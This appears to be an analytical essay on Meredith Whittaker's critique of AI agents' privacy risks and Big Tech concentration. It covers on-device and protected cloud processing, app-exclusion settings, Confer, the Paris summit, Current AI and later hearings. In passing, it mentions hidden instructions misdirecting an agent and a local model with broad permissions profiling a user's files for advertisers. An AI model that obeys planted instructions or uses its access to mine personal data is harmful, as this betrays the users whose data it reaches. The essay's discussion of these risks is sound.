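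Whittaker told Nolan that "no one wants AI in their messaging app" and called the benefits "yawn-inducing conveniences". That dismissal is too hasty, because Nolan reports some interest in translation and summaries, and an agent that operates apps could be far more than a convenience for someone who can't use a touchscreen.

Ana's informed consent answers the objection for her own calendar and card, but it doesn't cover Ben's message, because she can't consent for him. WhatsApp's Advanced Chat Privacy setting partly addresses this. Meta said in *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) that people could use the setting to keep messages in sensitive chats out of its AI features. But the setting applies to Meta's assistant inside WhatsApp and doesn't restrict an assistant built into the phone.

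### Processing on the device

If the model runs on Ana's phone, its maker doesn't need to receive her messages. According to an EFF guide written before Siri AI came out, Apple said it generated notification summaries on the device, so their text didn't have to go to its servers. When people used Gemini to write a WhatsApp message, Google by default kept a copy that human reviewers could read. Even if they turned off Gemini's history, Google kept the message for 72 hours.

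Local processing avoids sending data to the company's servers, but it doesn't protect against an intruder on the device or stop hidden instructions from misdirecting the agent. Recall is an example, since it worked locally from the beginning. jlund adds that a local model with broad permissions could go through someone's files to build a profile for advertisers.

### Protected cloud computing

Many tasks need a larger model than a phone can run. Apple, Meta and others therefore offer servers with a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware meant to keep even the server's owner from seeing the data inside. The hardware also issues a signed certificate of the code it is running, which the user's device can check before sending any data.

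Meta built such a system for WhatsApp and had the security company Trail of Bits audit it before launch. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports several flaws that compromised the system's privacy, all of which Meta has fixed. It is encouraging that the audit found them, but ordinary end-to-end encryption doesn't require users to trust the server's hardware at all. In Tech Policy Press' *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages?*, researchers concluded that trusted execution environments fall short of the strict confidentiality that end-to-end encryption provides.

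Fully homomorphic encryption would match that protection. It lets a server add two encrypted numbers and return an encrypted sum without learning any of the three. In principle, a server could run a whole model this way, but *AI Assistants* describes the method as far from practical for AI because it takes so much computing.

Protected servers are much better than ordinary ones, and they address much of Whittaker's complaint at South by Southwest about data in the cloud. In the November post, she replies that they still let the operating system companies decide how much privacy anyone gets. That is true, but her objection is about power, and a user who mainly wants to stop a company's employees from reading their messages may reasonably accept the arrangement.

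### Narrower permissions

Limiting what an agent can reach comes closest to solving the problem Whittaker describes, because an agent can't leak a message it never received. In October 2026, Apple added a setting to iOS 27.2 that lets users exclude chosen apps from Siri AI. *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI* (Klosowski, 2026) notes that the EFF had campaigned for this earlier in the year. So outside pressure can influence one of the three companies, though Apple still decides what the setting covers. At the end of November, Google had no equivalent for Gemini's automatic screen reading, and Android users could only turn screen reading off for every app at once.

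Apple's setting also leaves the decision to each user. Ana can exclude Signal from her assistant, but Ben can't do it for her, and most people never look at such settings. This is why Whittaker wants developers to control whether assistants can access their apps. If Signal could exclude itself, it could protect Ben's messages on Ana's phone without Ben having to ask her.

Websites could set limits too. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes a short file in which a site states what agents may do on its pages. A restaurant could use one to let agents book tables but do nothing else. But the file works only if agents follow it, and it doesn't protect messages on a phone.

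### Confer

Moxie Marlinspike, who founded Signal, has a different answer, a chatbot called Confer. Constantin (2026), in *Marlinspike says AI safety builds 'a machinery of mass surveillance'*, reports Marlinspike's claim that only users can read their Confer chats and that even he has no access. He compared an ordinary chatbot to "a huge group chat", because the company keeps the conversations for training and analysis. He also said the big AI companies could build a private service if they wanted to.

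Confer runs its models in trusted execution environments, so it has the strengths and weaknesses of protected servers. It helps protect the prompts people type into chatbots, but it doesn't stop an assistant from reading other apps. If someone tells Confer about an illness, the conversation still appears on her phone, and an assistant that can read the screen can read it.

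## The concentration critique and the summit's public interest AI agenda

Confer is a private company's alternative to the big chatbots. The organisers of the Paris summit wanted public alternatives, which they called public interest AI, and set up Current AI to fund them.

### How Current AI was to work

Current AI is a grantmaker, and its founders announced $400 million for it on 11 February 2025. *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (Current AI, 2025) lists three areas of work. Under "data", Current AI would open up datasets in fields such as healthcare, education and the media. Under "openness", it would support open standards and tools, and under "accountability", it would support audits, transparency and public involvement.

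Martin Tisné, who founded Current AI and was France's envoy for public interest AI, thought the bottleneck was data, not computing power. *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (Kahn, 2025) reports his argument that much of the data a cancer research model would need is not on the internet, but that governments often hold such data or could create it, provided they protect people's privacy. Tisné also wanted smaller models built for particular jobs, because they use less energy and are easier to check for bias. He thought the market "could go either way", towards a few firms with proprietary models or towards open ones.

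Tisné shared Whittaker's worry about concentration but was more hopeful about the remedy. If data is what newcomers lack, a few hundred million dollars could help them a great deal. In Whittaker's account, they also lack computing power and routes to users, so the companies that already have both may benefit most from new public data.

Current AI's seven core partners were the French government, four philanthropic organisations, Google and Salesforce. Macron said in the launch announcement that the project would contribute to "diversifying the market", even though Google, one of its funders, is among the companies that dominate that market. The project's named supporters included Arthur Mensch of Mistral and Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha, who had both shared a stage with Whittaker in Paris the previous May. Another was Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery delivery company Instacart and sat on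 OpenAI's board.

### The rest of the summit

France put €100 million into Current AI, less than a thousandth of the €109 billion that Macron announced for French AI. The comparison is a little unfair, because Mikalef and Pilain's *Paris AI Summit* describes the larger sum as private investment from French and foreign companies, and private investors expect a return. But it shows where most of the money was going. Macron also had 35 sites ready for data centres and offered investors France's nuclear electricity.

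European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen launched InvestAI, a plan to put €200 billion into European AI. It included a €20 billion fund for four "gigafactories", data centres for training very large models.

US Vice President JD Vance told the leaders on 11 February that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. AlgorithmWatch, in *AI Action Summit in Paris – a missed opportunity?* (2025), noted that he was pleased with the summit's "deregulatory flavor". Vance also said that when a large incumbent asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would help the public or the incumbent. This is a fair question, because big companies can afford lawyers that small ones can't. But he also promised that the most powerful AI systems would be built in America with American chips, which would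 leave most of the countries at the summit as customers of American companies.

The version of the summit's declaration published by the Prime Minister of Canada has 60 signatories: 58 countries, including China and India, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. The United States and Britain did not sign. Britain said it wanted more clarity on global governance and more about national security, so market concentration was not its stated objection.

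The declaration mentions concentration once, in a priority to help AI innovation by creating the right conditions for it and "avoiding market concentration driving industrial recovery and development". A missing comma makes this hard to read, but the signatories presumably meant that avoiding concentration would help industry recover.

To deliver on their priorities, the summit's signatories listed a platform for public interest AI, work on energy use, and observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. The list contains no commitment on mergers, cloud contracts or competition law. Only the platform bears on concentration, and it would fund alternatives to the dominant companies without restraining them.

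### Where the critics differed

The critics objected mostly to other parts of the summit, and several of them liked Current AI. The AI Now Institute, which Whittaker co-founded, sent its two directors to Paris as delegates. They strongly supported the French effort to build an open and decentralised alternative, but expected it to fail without an "equally robust commitment to highlighting the major distortions in today's AI market". Highlighting these distortions is a modest demand, because governments can acknowledge that the market favours a few giants more easily than they can change it.

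AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group based in Berlin and Zurich, also welcomed Current AI, but its main objection was to the push for bigger AI. In its view, many of the summit's initiatives shared the message that Europe needed more and bigger AI and lighter rules, which it summed up as "We need to copy-paste the US." Very large models use a lot of energy and water whoever owns them, so building a very large European AI company would address much of Macron's concern about dependence on America but very little of AlgorithmWatch's concern about size.

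Ownership mattered most to the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. In *The Paris AI Action Summit*, published a month before the event, von Thun and Nie warned that the summit would fail unless it tackled Big Tech's hold over cloud computing, chips, phones and browsers. They also complained that governments let these companies advise them on AI policy. They overstated their case by listing Mistral among the laboratories that Big Tech effectively controls, since Microsoft's known investment in Mistral was only €15 million.

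Abeba Birhane, who runs the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin and spoke on the summit's public interest panel, was the most sceptical. In *Bending the arc of AI towards the public interest*, she describes three common versions of the idea: giving universities and charities the means to build their own models, applying AI to social problems, and improving existing systems with better data. She thinks all three tend to give the public more AI without first establishing that people want any. She would prefer to support independent audits, investigative journalism, public records of government AI purchases, data workers' unions and lawsuits.

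In her best example, a large, accurate and representative health dataset could bring enormous benefits to a dominant company and none to the patients it describes. This is a serious problem for Tisné's plan because it can happen without anyone misusing the data. A free dataset is most valuable to whoever has the computing power to use it. Current AI could attach conditions that keep the largest companies out, but then the data would no longer be fully open.

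Birhane's broader claim, that AI is "inherently conservative, exploitative" even in the hands of civil society, is much harder to accept. Her own list of good initiatives includes Māori language technology, which suggests it matters a great deal who builds a system and for whom.

These disagreements would affect how Current AI spends its money. AI Now could support most of Current AI's planned grants and also ask governments to act on the market. Birhane would keep the accountability work and drop much of the rest.

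### The case for the organisers

Tisné had good reasons to accept money from Google and Salesforce. Both companies have engineers and cash, and turning them away would have made Current AI smaller without reducing Google's size. According to *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* (Stanciuc, 2026), the backers are not seeking a financial return. Google also has more data than almost anyone, so a public collection of recordings in a Nigerian language might well be worth more to a start-up in Lagos than to Google. Many governments can't afford such projects alone. Tisné told Kahn that countries other than the US and China are "more in the same boat" than they think.

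The drawback of Google's support is more likely to show in what Current AI doesn't fund. It is hard to imagine a fund with Google as a core partner paying for a lawsuit against Google, or for research into how to break up its cloud business. Nobody would propose such projects, so Google wouldn't have to forbid them.

There is also a strong case for the investment. If Europe doesn't build data centres, its developers will have to rent computing power abroad, under foreign law. Competition enforcement is too slow to be the only remedy. The European Commission opened its investigation into Google's shopping service in 2010, and the case ended in the EU's highest court in 2024. Even a quick victory would not have given Europe more computing power. Whittaker's history of the industry can support this argument as well as her own, since a country that has fallen behind because of decades of American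 investment might reasonably decide to invest.

An Amazon-owned data centre near Paris can provide local jobs and tax revenue, and might make service faster, but its location doesn't help a French customer who has a dispute with Amazon. Publicly funded gigafactories could do more for independence if European laboratories can use them on fair terms.

### How much influence Whittaker had

The documents give no sign that Whittaker shaped the summit's agenda. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) shows that Council officials circulated the declaration for adoption on 7 February, three days before her panel, and mentioned only "a minor update in the title". Fortune published the details of Current AI at 13:30 Paris time on the day of the panel, half an hour after it was due to start. Neither the declaration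 nor Current AI's launch announcement mentions her.

French officials had been thinking about concentration for some time. In 2024 the Commission de l'intelligence artificielle, a government advisory body that included Tisné, devoted a section of its report to whether AI should remain "in the hands of a few players". By late that year the summit's organisers wanted world leaders to discuss market concentration.

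Whittaker may have had some indirect influence before then. She had made the argument publicly for years, and in 2024 she wrote a paper with Gaël Varoquaux and Sasha Luccioni criticising the "bigger-is-better" approach to AI. Varoquaux had sat on the same French commission as Tisné, though the commission published its report before the paper came out. AlgorithmWatch attacked the "bigger-is-better" mentality a week after the summit. Birhane thanked Udbhav Tiwari, Whittaker's colleague at Signal, for comments on a draft. These connections and shared phrases show that the critics knew one another and used similar language, but not that Whittaker changed any government's mind.

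Others shared Whittaker's criticism. On the day of her panel, the Nobel prize-winning economist Daron Acemoğlu wrote in *Big Tech’s AI Isn’t The Future Europe Needs* (2025) that power over AI was "mostly concentrated in the hands of a few tech giants", and called for antitrust action against the dominant companies. That afternoon, Project Syndicate's *AI Action Summit* (2025), an event broadcast from inside the summit, opened with a session on competition and investment. The programme doesn't include Whittaker.

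Birhane's complaint that the summit overlooked concentration is therefore a little too strong. Speakers did discuss it, and governments put it in their declaration, but they didn't commit to doing anything about it. Whittaker's addition to the common criticism was the link with privacy, which Acemoğlu mentions only briefly in his article.

Her argument is probably most useful for judging what came out of the summit. The test it suggests is whether a project makes people less dependent on a few companies for data, computing power and routes to users. Anyone can apply this test to Current AI, although press reports of her panel don't show her doing so.

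### What Current AI has done since

Stanciuc reported that Current AI had commitments of just over $400 million in July 2026. It had announced almost the same sum at its launch seventeen months earlier. The MacArthur Foundation's *New Partnership to Promote Public Interest AI* gives the target as $2.5 billion over five years. Current AI had only begun to spend its money, using about $3.2 million so far. The full $400 million would cover only sixteen hours of Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026.

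Current AI's first product is an experimental chatbot called Alpha Chat, which it built with partners in seven weeks from open-source parts. EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot* describes Alpha Chat as the first milestone in a twelve-month project called AI Potluck. The chatbot runs on Apertus, a language model that two Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre developed. Current AI chose Apertus after evaluating models on where their data came from, how open they were, who governed them and how well they handled different languages.

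By Whittaker's standard, Alpha Chat does well on data. The Apertus team released its training data and methods along with the model, so outsiders can check what went into it. Users can delete all their data with one click. The chatbot doesn't pose as a person or try to keep people talking, and a nonprofit that sells no advertising has little reason to make it do so.

The evidence on computing power is more mixed. The Swiss team trained Apertus on a public supercomputer, which shows that a useful model doesn't have to come from a hyperscaler's data centre. But the supercomputer's chips came from Nvidia, and Apertus is much weaker than the best commercial models.

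Alpha Chat has made the least progress on reaching users, because people have to hear about it and seek it out. Current AI has since released a second version, and AI Potluck's *Make AI Yours* promises "Your language. Your data. Your rules." That may appeal to people whose languages the big companies serve badly, who are probably its best hope of finding an audience.

A general chatbot was a strange place to start, given what Tisné had said about data and smaller models for specific uses. It competes with the largest companies where they are strongest. But seven weeks is not long, and a working prototype shows outside developers that the open parts work together. A good public dataset for hospitals would be less visible but might be more useful.

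### The New Delhi summit

India hosted the next summit in February 2026. The working group closest to this subject, one of seven, was "Democratizing AI Resources". It dealt with giving more countries access to data and computing power, which could be very valuable to a country with neither. But it has more in common with Tisné's programme than with Whittaker's critique, because a country can get better access to computing and still buy it from the same three companies. Two months before the summit, Microsoft had promised to invest $17.5 billion in India, and Amazon had promised $35 billion by 2030.

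### What Whittaker proposed in March 2026

A month after New Delhi, Whittaker gave French deputies her own suggestions. According to the Assemblée nationale record, she dismissed the idea behind InvestAI. She said new companies could not break in under the conditions the giants had established, however many billions Europe set aside and however often people talked about gigafactories. When the inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, asked whether a European giant was a credible aim, Whittaker replied that she saw no way to reproduce the Americans' infrastructure in the short or medium term.

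Whittaker went too far in ruling out newcomers, since Anthropic and CoreWeave have both entered the market. But they needed enormous sums to do it, and the gigafactory fund is small by comparison. Amazon plans to spend as much as the whole fund in less than six weeks. Her advice not to copy the hyperscalers therefore makes sense given Europe's budget, even if the reason she gave is exaggerated.

Whittaker wanted governments to look at smaller models and test them in real use. She said large models that do well on standard tests often fail in practice, for example because a hospital's nurses can't connect them to its other systems. When Chatelain asked which smaller models would do better, Whittaker named none at the hearing but offered to answer in writing. Businesses pay billions for large models, so they evidently find some of them useful. Still, a hospital could find out which works better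 for it by trying a large model and a small one on the same work.

Tisné and Whittaker are close on this point, and she also told the deputies that research, health and defence need more carefully made data. Current AI could fund much of what she described. The larger difference is that Whittaker wanted governments to use their power as customers. Governments buy a great deal from the big technology companies, and she said they should insist on much more robust systems. She cited a failure a year earlier that had brought down organisations wholly dependent on one supplier.

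This is her most practical proposal, because a ministry can put a security requirement in a contract without waiting for a court or a new law. It works best before the ministry signs, since a customer who can't leave has little bargaining power. Whittaker did not ask the deputies to break up any company, which is surprising from a former adviser to Lina Khan. Acemoğlu went further and called for antitrust action.

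She also wanted infrastructure that outsiders can verify. Éric Bothorel, a deputy, objected that Android is open source but still not transparent. Whittaker agreed that publishing code is only a start. Signal relies on outside experts who keep examining its system, and she wished Apple would allow the same scrutiny of iOS.

Governments could combine the last two proposals by buying only what independent experts can inspect. If a ministry applied that rule to training data, it would exclude nearly every leading commercial model, and Apertus would be one of the few left. The ministry would then have to decide how much performance it was willing to give up.
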